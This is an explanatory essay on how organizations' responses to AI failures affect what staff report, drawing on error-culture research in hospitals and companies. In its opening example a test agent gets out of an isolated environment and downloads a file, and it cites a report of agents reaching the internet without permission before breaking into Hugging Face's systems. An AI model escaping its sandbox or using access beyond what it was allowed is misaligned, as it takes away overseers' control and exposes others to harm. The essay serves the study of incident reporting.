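# How organizations' responses to AI failures shape what gets reported

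## AI failures, reports and two kinds of response

AI systems regularly do things that the people who build and run them did not want. Automated monitors catch some of these failures, and testers, support staff, customers and engineers reading logs catch much of the rest. Whether these people report what they find depends in part on how they expect the organization to react. AI companies and their regulators now face a version of a problem that researchers have studied for decades in hospitals, audit firms and aviation, where most errors are human.

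Suppose an engineer at an AI company leaves a test agent running overnight. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) The test environment should have no internet connection, but in the morning the engineer finds in the logs that the agent downloaded a file from a public website. Nothing broke, and no customer noticed. The engineer can close the gap and say nothing, mention it to a colleague, tell a manager, or file a report with the security team. The security team may stop the test and ask who set up the network, and if it was the engineer, they could be blamed.

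Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in 2026 a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission, weeks before the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Failures, incidents and near misses

An *AI failure* is an AI system doing something that its developer or deployer did not intend or would not accept, whether or not harm follows. The overnight download is one example. Another is a chatbot that follows its instructions exactly and gives a customer dangerous advice. The definition includes "would not accept" to cover cases like the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines a "malfunction" as a system failing to operate as its developer or user intended, and that wording might not cover such cases.

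A *developer* builds and trains an AI model. A *deployer* uses one in its own products or operations, even if the only users are its own staff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, calls staff-only use internal deployment. A company can be both a developer and a deployer, for example when its engineers write code with a model it has built but not released.

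An *incident* is a failure that caused harm or crossed a boundary that the organization or a law treats as serious. A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. The classification can depend on the company's rules. In the engineer's case, the download is an incident if the company treats the wall between test agents and the internet as a serious boundary. Under looser rules it is a near miss, and perhaps nobody has to record it.

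Published definitions disagree on this point, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization whose definitions many regulators borrow, counts an event as an AI incident only if it led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or damage to property. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard" (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes both harm and "near harm". Aviation, the field that inspired the database, uses a different distinction. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns someone first. Under the OECD's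 definition the engineer has at most a hazard to report, but an aviation regulator would probably want to hear about the equivalent event in an aircraft.

Near misses provide much of the same information as accidents but cause far less harm, which is why *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls them a valuable source of learning. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

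A *red team* is a group assigned to find a system's failures by attacking or stress-testing it. A long list of failures is evidence that the team did good work, whereas the report from the engineer with the overnight logs could look like an admission of fault.

### Blame and learning

Suppose the engineer files the report. In a blame-oriented organization, the manager first asks who misconfigured the network. That person gets a warning, the write-up goes to a handful of senior people, and everyone else learns only that a colleague got into trouble. In a learning-oriented organization, the manager wants to know how the agent was able to get out. Perhaps the template for new test environments leaves one connection open by default. The team fixes the template and tells every other team that copied it.

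Both responses fix the flaw in this one test, but only the learning response also leads to fixes in other tests that share it. The inquiry takes time, however, and a detailed account of an unfixed security flaw can help an attacker, so it is reasonable to restrict some information until the flaw is fixed. A blame-oriented organization differs in keeping the restriction after the fix.

Psychologists distinguish two attitudes behind these responses. *Error management* means accepting that errors will happen and working to detect, discuss, correct and learn from them quickly, while *error prevention* means trying to stop them from happening. The two are compatible, and van Dyck, Frese and colleagues (2005) recommend both in *Organizational error management culture and its impact on performance*. Their examples of error management include the undo function in software and the containment structure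 around a nuclear reactor, which limit the effects of a mistake but don't prevent it.

*Error aversion* means treating errors as shameful or punishable, so that people fear and hide them. An *error climate* is what members of a group expect to happen when an error comes to light. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) contrasts an open climate, where colleagues accept mistakes as long as people learn from them and do not repeat them, with a blame climate, where the motto is "get it right the first time". A manager may repeat that motto to encourage high standards, without meaning to frighten anyone, but its effect depends on what staff think will happen to someone who gets it wrong.

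*Psychological safety* is a shared belief that one can speak up, ask questions, object or admit a mistake without being punished or humiliated. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Amy Edmondson, the Harvard researcher most closely associated with the idea, attributes it to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than to whole organizations, so a company-wide policy on openness may mean little to an engineer whose team lead shouts at people.

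A *just culture* is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still disciplining recklessness and deliberate harm. It needs a way to tell these apart, and van Dyck and colleagues provide one by separating unintended errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. The engineer made an error if they mistyped a firewall setting, but committed a violation if they switched off the isolation to save an hour, knowing the rules forbade it. A just culture allows punishment for the violation. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends just culture for AI as a way to keep accountability without the finger-pointing that distracts from how an accident happened.

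A related practice is the *blameless review*, an investigation into how a failure became possible that sets aside who deserves punishment. Most advocates don't promise that nobody will be punished, although the name suggests it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from past disasters, describes the practice as investigating to improve the system instead of treating individual blame as the *primary* remedy. That description leaves room for discipline later, in a separate process.

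Research on errors is mostly about people and their own mistakes, but an AI failure may not clearly be anyone's mistake. The agent may have got out because of the network settings, how the developer trained the model, or a combination that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That could make the failure easier for the engineer to report, because there is less to confess. But the engineer might still be just as afraid of delaying the launch or embarrassing the colleagues whose model it is.

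### From failure to public report

Before the public can learn of an AI failure, someone must notice it and tell a colleague or manager. The organization then investigates, and someone tells outsiders, such as a regulator, an affected customer, other developers or the press. Cases drop out at every stage, for different reasons.

Noticing AI failures depends on tools as well as people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, even though those services presumably had decent monitoring.

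American hospitals offer unusually complete figures for the later stages. The inspector general of the US health department identified harm to patients in a sample of 770 people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2018. The inspectors then asked the hospitals what they had done about 266 of these cases of harm. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals' systems had captured 35% of the 266 cases and missed 49%, and the inspectors could not tell for the other 16%. The systems were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

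For 46% of the missed events, staff said they had not considered the event to be harm, and for 18% they said the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. Fear of blame was not the main reason they gave. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspectors' own summary, traces this largely to narrow definitions of harm. Staff might prefer that explanation to admitting that they were afraid. Even so, it suggests that a bad error climate does not explain every missing report, and that the dispute over what counts as an AI incident matters for reporting.

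Hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which inspectors had enough information to see what followed, and 11 of those investigations led to changes such as staff training or closer monitoring. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required an external report for 15 of the 94 captured events, and hospitals made five of those reports. They made another seven voluntarily. In total, hospitals reported 12 of the 94 captured events, about one in eight, to an outside body.

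### Why counting reports misleads

The early stages reduce to a short identity. If *F* is the number of failures, *n* the share that someone notices and *r* the share of noticed failures that someone reports, the number of reports *R* is

$$R = F \times n \times r$$

In a 1996 study of drug errors on hospital wards, Edmondson argued that a detected error rate reflects both the errors people make and their willingness to report them, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

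| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 60 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 90% |
| Failures noticed | 50 | 54 |
| Share of those reported | 40% | 80% |
| Reports | 20 | about 43 |
| Failures that nobody reported | 80 | about 17 |

Team B has 40% fewer failures than Team A but more than twice as many reports. An executive who ranks the teams by reports will praise Team A, even though 80 of its failures were never reported to management. Raw report counts are therefore an unreliable measure of safety. The ranking is wrong whenever the safer team reports a higher share of its failures and the ratio between the two reporting rates is larger than the ratio between the failure counts. Here Team B reports 72% of its failures and Team A reports 20%, a ratio of 3.6, while Team A has only 1.67 times as many failures.

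Trends over time mislead in the same way. If Team A adopted Team B's habits overnight and fixed nothing, its reports would jump from 20 to 72. If a manager punished someone and the share reported fell from 40% to 20%, reports would drop to 10, which would look like progress on a chart.

This is only an accounting identity, and it assumes that each report describes one real failure. False alarms and duplicate reports break that assumption. Recurring failures do too, because Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether to count the repeats as one incident or many. The three quantities also affect each other. People who talk about errors help their colleagues spot the next one, which raises the share noticed, and good repairs reduce future failures. A team that becomes more open might therefore see its reports rise and then fall.

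In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed reports from English acute hospitals and found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate. They advised against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety, although the regulator was already looking at these rates.

Public tallies of AI incidents are weaker evidence still, because whether an event is counted also depends on people outside the organization. The OECD's incident monitor starts from clusters of news articles, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, so an event that no journalist covered cannot appear. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. Reporting was voluntary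 and unrewarded, and four named people had submitted about half of the entries. Tesla had the most incidents of any deployer, with 39. That might reflect how its cars behave, how many are on the road or how much reporters like writing about them, and the count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Interpreting a report count requires an independent estimate of at least one other term. Edmondson thought it infeasible in most real workplaces to separate actual errors from detected ones. This may be easier with software than in a hospital ward, because a company can plant failures. Auditing researchers already do this, and Gold and colleagues note that reviewers in such experiments rarely find more than half of the planted errors. If Team A's managers planted 20 failures and received reports of four, they could estimate that a fifth of all failures get reported, and that 20 reports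 of real failures mean about 100 occurred. The estimate of 100 would be rough with so few plants, and it would be too low if the planted failures were easier to spot or less embarrassing to report than real ones.

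## What research on error culture has found

Most researchers who study error culture ask members of an organization how people there treat mistakes, then compare the answers with a measure of how well the organization performs. They don't count errors or reports. A company might deal competently with the errors it knows about and never hear of the rest, so a link between a healthy error culture and higher profits may be weak evidence of whether staff speak up.

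### Measuring error culture

The questionnaire that van Dyck and colleagues published in 2005 is now a common measure of error culture. They reworded an existing questionnaire about individuals' attitudes to their own errors so that it describes what people in an organization generally do. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (does not apply at all) to 5 (applies completely).

Seventeen statements measure *error management culture*, the everyday practices of talking about errors, sharing knowledge of them, helping colleagues who have made one, and detecting, analysing and correcting them quickly. Communication is probably the most important of these practices, according to the paper, yet most of the statements concern analysis and correction, such as whether people try to work out what caused a mistake. Three are about getting help from colleagues, and only one describes people volunteering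 an error so that others can avoid it.

Eleven more statements measure *error aversion culture*. Five are about strain, meaning whether people feel stressed, embarrassed or afraid when they make mistakes. The other six are about concealment. One is the motto "Why admit an error when no one will find out?" and another is that employees who admit errors "are asking for trouble". These six relate much more directly to reporting than anything on the first scale.

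The researchers came to doubt that strain and concealment belong together. Someone who cares about the work may feel terrible about an error and report it at once for the same reason. The two scales are not simply opposites, either. Among the Dutch companies in the first survey, the correlation between them was only −0.20, which was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.) A company can therefore score fairly high on both, perhaps because its people analyse the errors that come to light and hide the others.

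### Two surveys of companies

Van Dyck and colleagues approached 300 companies in the Netherlands, each with 100 to 500 employees, in industries from construction to banking. Of these, 65 returned enough questionnaires to use, with about five managers answering for each company. The same managers rated how far their company had achieved its main goal and how successful it was compared with its competitors. For 25 companies, the researchers also had an independent score of financial health, which a Dutch consultancy calculated by comparing firms with others that had become insolvent.

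They then repeated the survey in Germany, where 47 of 269 companies took part. The financial measure there was return on assets, which is profit plus interest costs as a share of the capital invested.

| Relationship with error management culture | Dutch companies | German companies |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with self-rated success | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with the financial measure | 0.46 (25 companies) | 0.32 |
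| Coefficient for self-rated success, after controls | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Coefficient for the financial measure, after controls | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Controls | Age, size, industry | Size, industry, previous year's return on assets |

The coefficients are standardized, so 0.27 means that a German company one standard deviation above another in error management culture had a return on assets about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, if the two matched on the controls. All eight coefficients are statistically significant.

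Error aversion, by contrast, had no significant relationship with either outcome among the Dutch companies, and the German questionnaire did not include it. The concealment statements were therefore compared with performance only once, as part of a mixed scale that showed no significant relationship. Given the small sample and the problem with the scale, this is weak evidence that concealment is harmless, but the survey does not support the common claim that hiding errors costs a company money.

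A correlational design cannot establish that error management culture raised performance. A capable chief executive could produce both. Success could also come first, since a company with money to spare can more easily be relaxed about mistakes. The German survey controlled for the previous year's profits to address this second possibility, but its timing weakens the control. The researchers sent out the questionnaires in autumn 1998 and measured profit for the whole of that year. By then the managers probably knew whether the year was going well, and those with good results may have described their colleagues more generously. Self-rated success has a further problem, because the same managers rated both the culture and the success.

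By one study's estimate, improving a manufacturer's error culture by one standard deviation would raise its return on assets from 7.7% to 10%. This assumes that the whole association between error culture and return on assets is causal.

Only managers answered the questionnaires, and van Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that junior staff may see the culture differently. The managers had ordinary commercial errors in mind. One company printed three million letters whose addresses did not line up with the envelope windows, and another hired the same 17 temporary workers through two agencies. None of the examples concerned safety. They are more like the everyday failures of a customer service chatbot than like an AI agent getting out of its test environment.

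Interviews with 16 managers at eight of the Dutch companies came closer to addressing error reporting. Only one manager said that the company had an explicit approach to errors, which was to prevent them. At a retail company, workers were supposed to stamp their work with an identification code, but some left it off so that nobody could trace a mistake to them. Managers who described more blame and punishment tended to describe less error management, with a correlation of −0.64 based on only 13 interviews.

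### Edmondson's hospital units

Amy Edmondson's 1996 study is more useful for understanding reporting because she had error counts from an independent source. She expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's summary of her paper, she found higher error rates in units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly.

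The study covered eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators independent of Edmondson looked for drug errors. Each day they read patients' charts and visited the unit informally to ask about problems, and staff could also send them confidential written reports. They counted an event if it caused preventable harm or could have caused harm. The rates ranged tenfold across units, from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days (one patient day is one patient in hospital for one day).

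Edmondson separately sent a survey to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. A second researcher observed and interviewed staff in all eight units without seeing the survey results or the error counts, then ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

Managers treated errors very differently from unit to unit. Harvard Magazine reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked with staff about their own mistakes.

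Units with higher detected error rates tended to have higher ratings for the nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74), better relationships among members (0.74) and members who thought the unit performed better (0.76). Edmondson concluded that staff were more willing to report errors under open managers, and that where errors have serious consequences, this willingness may affect the detected rate more than the actual number of errors does.

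### Did the well-led units make more errors?

The alternative explanation is that the units with higher error counts did make more errors. Hospitals may have given their best managers the hardest units, where patients were sicker and needed more drugs, or friendly units may have been a little careless.

Edmondson had some evidence that sicker patients and heavier drug use did not explain the higher recorded error rates in well-led units. Those conditions should also have caused more drug harm that did not involve human error, such as unforeseeable reactions. The investigators recorded this kind of harm too, and Edmondson found no sign that it was more common in well-led units. The comparison does not rule out carelessness, which would increase only preventable harm.

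A better test separates the errors by how investigators learned of them. Chart review can find errors that nobody reported, so it should have found more in well-led units if those units made more errors. If staff there only reported more of their errors, the relationship between leadership and errors should be strongest among errors that investigators would have missed without a voluntary report.

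| Correlation with ratings of the nurse manager | Errors known only from voluntary reports | Errors also found by chart review |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Setting direction | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The pattern favours Edmondson's interpretation, and only the correlations for voluntary reports are statistically significant. But with only eight units, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. A rough test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 0.79 and 0.31 more than one time in five.

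Chart review also depends partly on candour, since staff write the charts. A frightened nurse may leave an awkward detail out of the notes as well as the reports. If so, the chart-review figures are too low in the punitive units, and the correlation between good leadership and the true number of errors was even weaker than 0.31.

The direct measures of willingness to report give Edmondson's explanation less support. The error rate had a correlation of 0.55 with a score for willingness to report, and 0.44 with a survey item on whether the unit holds mistakes against people, where a higher score meant that it did so less. Neither correlation was significant, although the units did differ on both measures. Her explanation depends on these attitudes, but they predicted the error rate less well than general opinions of the manager did. The independent observer's ranking supports her explanation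 more, since it closely matched the error rates except for one unit that was clearly out of place.

Greater reporting is the more likely explanation, but the evidence cannot rule out some real difference in errors. Edmondson suggested that open units might actually make fewer errors, but called this speculation that her data could not directly support.

Later nursing research found a different pattern. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe developed a measure of the behaviours they thought made up a safety culture, and found that units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors. In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, they again used reported errors as the outcome, in 78 nursing units, and looked for added benefits from trust in the manager.

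These results and Edmondson's can both be true, because under the identity for report counts, the total can rise or fall as a culture improves. But without an independent check such as chart review, the lower counts do not establish that the units with higher scores were safer.

### Training people to make errors

Experiments can settle causal questions that surveys leave open, and the largest group of experiments concerns training. In *error management training*, the trainer gives people only basic information about a task, lets them explore it on their own and tells them to welcome their mistakes. The instructions include slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The usual alternative is a step-by-step tutorial designed to prevent errors.

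Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{error management}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

The overall effect was 0.44 standard deviations in favour of error management training. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with this training did better than about 67% of the comparison group.

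The effect varied widely around this average. Error management training gave no significant advantage during the training itself, since people who are exploring make mistakes and lose time. On tests after the training, the effect was 0.56. It was 0.80 on tests that required people to work out new solutions and 0.20 on tests that resembled the practice tasks. Some individual studies found the opposite. In one that taught people to search electronic databases, the group with step-by-step guidance outperformed the error management group by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

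Most of the comparisons also combine freedom to explore with encouragement to make errors. Some studies isolated the encouragement by giving both groups the same freedom but only one group the encouraging instructions. The effect in those studies was 0.19, which is significant but less than half the overall figure. This smaller effect is the better guide to what changing attitudes towards errors achieves by itself.

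All of these studies measured performance. Twenty-one taught people, mostly students, to use software or search databases, and the other three used computerized decision tasks. Trainees had no reason to hide a mistake such as clicking the wrong menu, because it harmed nobody and the trainer had just encouraged them to make errors. The experiments provide good evidence that people learn from errors when they feel free to make them, but no evidence on whether employees will report an error that could keep them from being promoted.

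### Setting the climate of a team

Two sets of experiments published in 2022 tested groups instead of individuals. *How to Induce an Error Management Climate* describes one with 180 students in 60 teams of three. Each team had ten minutes to build the tallest possible tower from dry spaghetti with a marshmallow on top, and another ten to build a track that would keep a marble rolling for as long as possible.

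Before starting, a third of the teams read that they should experiment, discuss what went wrong and be glad when the structure collapsed. Another third was told that the most successful teams had made the most errors and talked about them openly. The rest read that errors waste time and cause stress, so they should work carefully and avoid them. Each team then used a flipchart to write down its own principles for dealing with errors.

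Teams in the first two groups rated their error management climate higher afterwards and performed better than the teams warned about errors. The two ways of encouraging teams did not differ significantly in their effects. Because the researchers assigned teams at random, the instructions very likely caused the gap between encouraged and warned teams. But the experiment had no neutral group, so it is less clear how much the encouragement helped performance and how much the warnings hurt it.

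Klamar, Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Error Management Culture*, obtained weaker results with similar instructions. In their first experiment, 46 student teams ranked 15 items of equipment by their usefulness for survival on the moon, then did the same for survival at sea. Encouraging errors greatly changed how the teams described their culture but had no detectable effect on how close they came to the experts' rankings.

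Their second experiment measured communication as well as performance. It put 309 American online workers into 128 teams of two or three, which used a chat window to write a marketing plan for a new product. Again the instructions had no direct effect on performance. The researchers did find an indirect path. Teams with the full error management instructions reported a stronger error management culture, teams that reported a stronger culture exchanged more words, and those that exchanged more words produced more ideas and better ones. Multiplying the standardized coefficients along the path gives the size of the effect on quality:

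$$0.40 \times 0.24 \times 0.43 \approx 0.04$$

This effect is tiny, and the lower end of its confidence interval rounds to zero. The researchers controlled only the first step, so teams that were keener to begin with might have both talked more and written better plans. The measure of communication was also very broad, counting every word in the chat, whether the team was admitting a mistake or choosing a slogan.

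The spaghetti tower and moon survival results may differ because of whether people could see their errors as they worked. A tower that falls over gives instant feedback, whereas the survival teams learned what they had got wrong only after they had finished. The training studies offer weak support for this explanation. Keith and Frese found a significant benefit where the task gave clear feedback and no significant benefit where it did not, although the difference between the two groups of studies narrowly missed significance. Encouragement to learn from errors may do little for people who cannot tell that they have made one, and AI developers often have trouble telling when their models have failed.

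In the second experiment, some teams received shorter instructions that encouraged errors but did not ask participants to write down two principles and keep them in view. These teams rated their culture no higher than teams told to avoid errors, a result relevant to managers who want to change a culture by announcement. Klamar and colleagues wondered whether even participants given the full instructions had adopted a new culture or had merely repeated the instructions back to them. A company that surveys its staff after a campaign on openness could have the same doubt.

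Existing organizations are harder to change than groups of strangers, and harder to study. The tower experiment used students partly because most of the organizations its researchers approached refused to take part, out of concern about the risks. In *Error reframing*, Cusin and Goujon-Belghit examined an attempt to change how staff regarded errors at MAIF, a French mutual insurance company with just under 7,000 employees. Between 2012 and 2015, MAIF wrote a "right to error" into several official documents to reassure staff as it gave them more autonomy. From 28 interviews and company records, they concluded that leaders can change how people regard errors, but only under certain conditions and within limits. They knew of no earlier study of a deliberate change of this kind. Because the interviews took place after the event, they cannot establish whether MAIF's staff reported more errors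 than before.

The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Michael Frese, who helped develop the idea of error management, is an author of the company surveys, the review of training studies and the experiments by Klamar and colleagues. Those experiments had mixed results, which is some reassurance that the group publishes findings that do not support its theory.

### When learning and safety conflict

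Encouraging people to explore can also produce more errors. Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern (2009), in *Active learning*, studied resident physicians, who are doctors in specialist training. They compared the priority a ward gave to safety with its *active learning climate*, meaning how far it encouraged residents to ask questions, seek feedback, explore and experiment.

Katz-Navon and colleagues studied 123 residents on 25 wards. Where the active learning climate was weak, a higher priority on safety was associated with better safety performance, as earlier studies had found. Where the climate was strong, the relationship was U-shaped, with the fewest errors on wards that gave safety a moderate priority and more on wards that gave it either little priority or the most. Strong safety practices by managers reduced the errors associated with active learning.

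In the study's explanation, exploring and experimenting give a learner more chances to err. That accounts for the extra errors on active wards, but it less clearly explains why a very high priority on safety should add to them. Psych Safety's *Errors in Organizations*, a summary of a review of the field, describes experimentation and safety as conflicting demands. If one supervisor urges a resident to try things and another urges the resident to take no chances, the resident may do neither well. Some of the rise could also be a rise in detection, because residents who ask questions and seek feedback make their errors visible, and staff who care intensely about safety look harder for errors. The study is correlational and cannot separate these explanations.

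*Errors in Organizations*, the review by Lei, Naveh and Novikov, covers about 65 studies from 25 years. Eitan Naveh also worked on the study of residents. A recurring theme is that practices that reduce errors up to a point can increase them when an organization takes them further. Suppressing errors in one place can also produce them in another, and reacting to an error too quickly or too slowly can cause new ones.

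Another study in the review, by Hannes Leroy and colleagues, found that giving priority to safety reduced errors most in teams with high psychological safety. This finding is compatible with the apparently contrary result for residents if an organization can make it safe to speak about errors while restricting where people may make them. Psychological safety is different from active learning, since a nurse may feel able to admit a wrong dose without having been encouraged to experiment with doses. An AI developer could, for example, let engineers try risky configurations in an isolated test system, forbid them elsewhere, and welcome reports of failures in both settings.

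### Evidence on reporting itself

Only a few of these studies measured reporting as an outcome, and nearly all of those were in hospitals. The most direct evidence of behaviour is still Edmondson's finding about errors that came to light only through voluntary reports. *Work Environment and Error Reporting by Nurses* supports it with a survey in which a unit's safety climate, its nurse manager's behaviour and nurses' sense of psychological safety were all significant factors in whether nurses reported errors.

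Leroy's team measured both errors and willingness to report them. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes how they asked 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals whether head nurses' actions matched what they told staff about safety, then looked at the teams' errors six months later. The delay makes it less likely that recent errors had influenced people's opinions of their manager. However, saying in a survey that you would report a mistake is easier than reporting one to your manager.

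In all of these studies, staff who consider their manager open are more willing to report errors, and this association is reasonably well established for nurses. The direction of causation is less certain, since a manager may seem open because staff bring problems early, while they are still small and easy to forgive. Fear is also only part of the reason staff don't report errors. Some don't know what to report or how, and a kinder manager would not do much to change that. According to *The association between attendings’ feedback and residents’ reporting of near-misses*, the body that accredits American medical training found that residents often failed to report near misses because they did not understand what a near miss was or how to report one.

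None of the training or team experiments counted reports. A suitable test would change how managers respond to errors in randomly chosen working teams, then compare the number of reports with an independent count of errors. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that a less punitive response *causes* more reporting in organizations has weaker support than the claim that encouraging errors helps people learn. The size of any such effect is unknown, as is whether it holds for failures like those of AI systems, where the person reporting may have made no mistake.

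## How people decide whether to report an error

*Error reporting in organizations* (Zhao and Olivera, 2006) describes three phases that people go through when they make a mistake or find one at work. They detect the error, assess the situation by weighing the drawbacks of reporting it against the benefits, and choose a response. They can report the error, fix it without telling anyone, or hide it.

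People have to recognize an error before they can decide whether to report it. If an engineer's test agent downloads a file overnight, for example, the engineer first has to open the logs and recognize that the download was an error rather than normal traffic. The engineer may then wonder who will get into trouble, how long the paperwork will take and whether anyone will act on the report.

### Errors that nobody thinks to report

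Hospital data give a rough idea of how many errors drop out in each phase. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) draws on 302 cases of harm that physicians identified by reviewing the records of a random sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Inspectors asked the hospitals whether staff had entered each case in an incident reporting system, and 189 hospitals answered about 293 cases.

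All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the 293 cases, including just two of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death. The inspectors asked the hospitals' administrators to explain each missing report.

| What happened, according to the hospital | Share of harm events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
| Staff probably did not see the event as something to report | 62% |
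| Staff commonly report such events but did not report this one | 25% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) If the administrators were right, staff didn't consider the consequences of a report for most of the harmful events. They did so for at most 39% of the events, and reported a little over a third of those.

The 62% includes events that no perceptible error had caused, expected side effects, and common kinds of harm. Staff reported only one of 17 events related to catheters, a common source of infection, but they reported every patient fall, which hospitals often focus on in their safety work. The inspectors interviewed administrators at the 34 hospitals with at least one report, and none of the hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. Engineers at an AI company could similarly fail to report a model's invented citations if they see them so often that they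 stop thinking of them as failures.

For the remaining 25%, administrators suspected that staff either lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. Administrators did not cite fear as a reason, but they are poorly placed to know whether a nurse was afraid. The inspectors also warned that hospitals might have held back some reports because of confidentiality or legal liability, in which case 14% is too low.

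The inspectors' 2025 study found that hospitals had captured 35% of harm events, but this is not directly comparable with the 2012 figure of 14%. The 2012 figure covers incident reporting alone, while the 2025 figure also counts events captured by other surveillance systems. According to Fierce Healthcare, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. The increase is therefore poor evidence that staff became more willing to speak up.

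Recognizing harm was still the main difficulty in 2025. Staff did not consider many of the missed events to be harm, and they could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget. Only 8% were events that staff said their systems should have captured.

### A simple model of the choice

Once someone has recognized an error, a short inequality can represent the decision. The person reports when

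$$b + qK > pS$$

Here *b* is the benefit of reporting, *q* is the chance that someone discovers the failure to report, and *K* is the penalty for it. *p* is the chance of being punished for reporting, and *S* is the size of that punishment. Either penalty can be informal, such as a colleague's resentment or a worse performance review. The benefit can include a clear conscience.

Suppose that for the engineer *b* = 2, *q* = 0.1, *K* = 50 and *S* = 20. The units are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes matter. The left side is then

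$$2 + 0.1 \times 50 = 7$$

In a company where reports usually end badly, with *p* = 0.6, the right side is 0.6 × 20 = 12, and the engineer stays silent. In a more forgiving company, with *p* = 0.2, the right side is 4, and an equally conscientious engineer reports the same failure. The decision changes at *p* = 7/20, or 0.35.

The engineer's decision depends on their estimate of *p*, which may be far from the true value. A company might punish only one report in 50, but if that case was dramatic and widely known, staff may behave as though the chance were much higher. A *chilling effect* is silence among people who were not punished themselves but saw or heard of someone who was. In this example, a story that raises the engineer's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6 is enough to produce it.

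The inequality compares reporting with silence, but the engineer can also fix the problem quietly, which makes reporting less attractive. The engineer already gets the satisfaction of closing the gap, so *b* shrinks to the extra value of telling others. The fix also removes some of the evidence, so *q* falls. If *b* drops to 0.5 and *q* to 0.02, the left side is only 1.5, and the engineer stays silent even in the forgiving company, where the right side is 4. The test is now secure, but every other team that copied the same network template still has the gap. Near misses are probably the failures most likely to stay hidden this way, because no injured person or angry customer will reveal them later.

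People do not calculate like this. Many report an error immediately because they think they should, and others are too ashamed to think clearly about the odds. The model is useful mainly for separating the things an organization can change.

### Penalties for staying silent

An organization that wants more reports can make reporting safer by lowering *p* or *S*. Some industries even promise immunity to people who report. An organization can also make silence riskier by raising the penalty for concealment or the chance of discovery. If the punitive company raised the penalty from 50 to 120, the left side would become 2 + 0.1 × 120 = 14. That exceeds 12, so the engineer would report, even though reporting would be no safer than before. With the penalty still at 50, the engineer would report if better monitoring raised *q*, the chance of discovery, above 0.2.

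The difficulty is that a penalty for concealment applies only to people who knew about the failure. An engineer who never opens the logs has nothing to conceal. Reporting is worth *b* − *pS* to the engineer and silence is worth −*qK*, so the value of having noticed a failure is the better of the two:

$$\max(b - pS,\; -qK)$$

Not having noticed is worth zero, as long as nobody gets into trouble for failing to look.

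| Chance that a report brings punishment (*p*) | Penalty for silence (*K*) | Value of reporting | Value of silence | Choice | Value of having noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | −10 | −5 | Silence | −5 |
| 0.6 | 120 | −10 | −12 | Report | −10 |
| 0.2 | 50 | −2 | −5 | Report | −2 |
| 0.2 | 120 | −2 | −12 | Report | −2 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 1 | −5 | Report | 1 |

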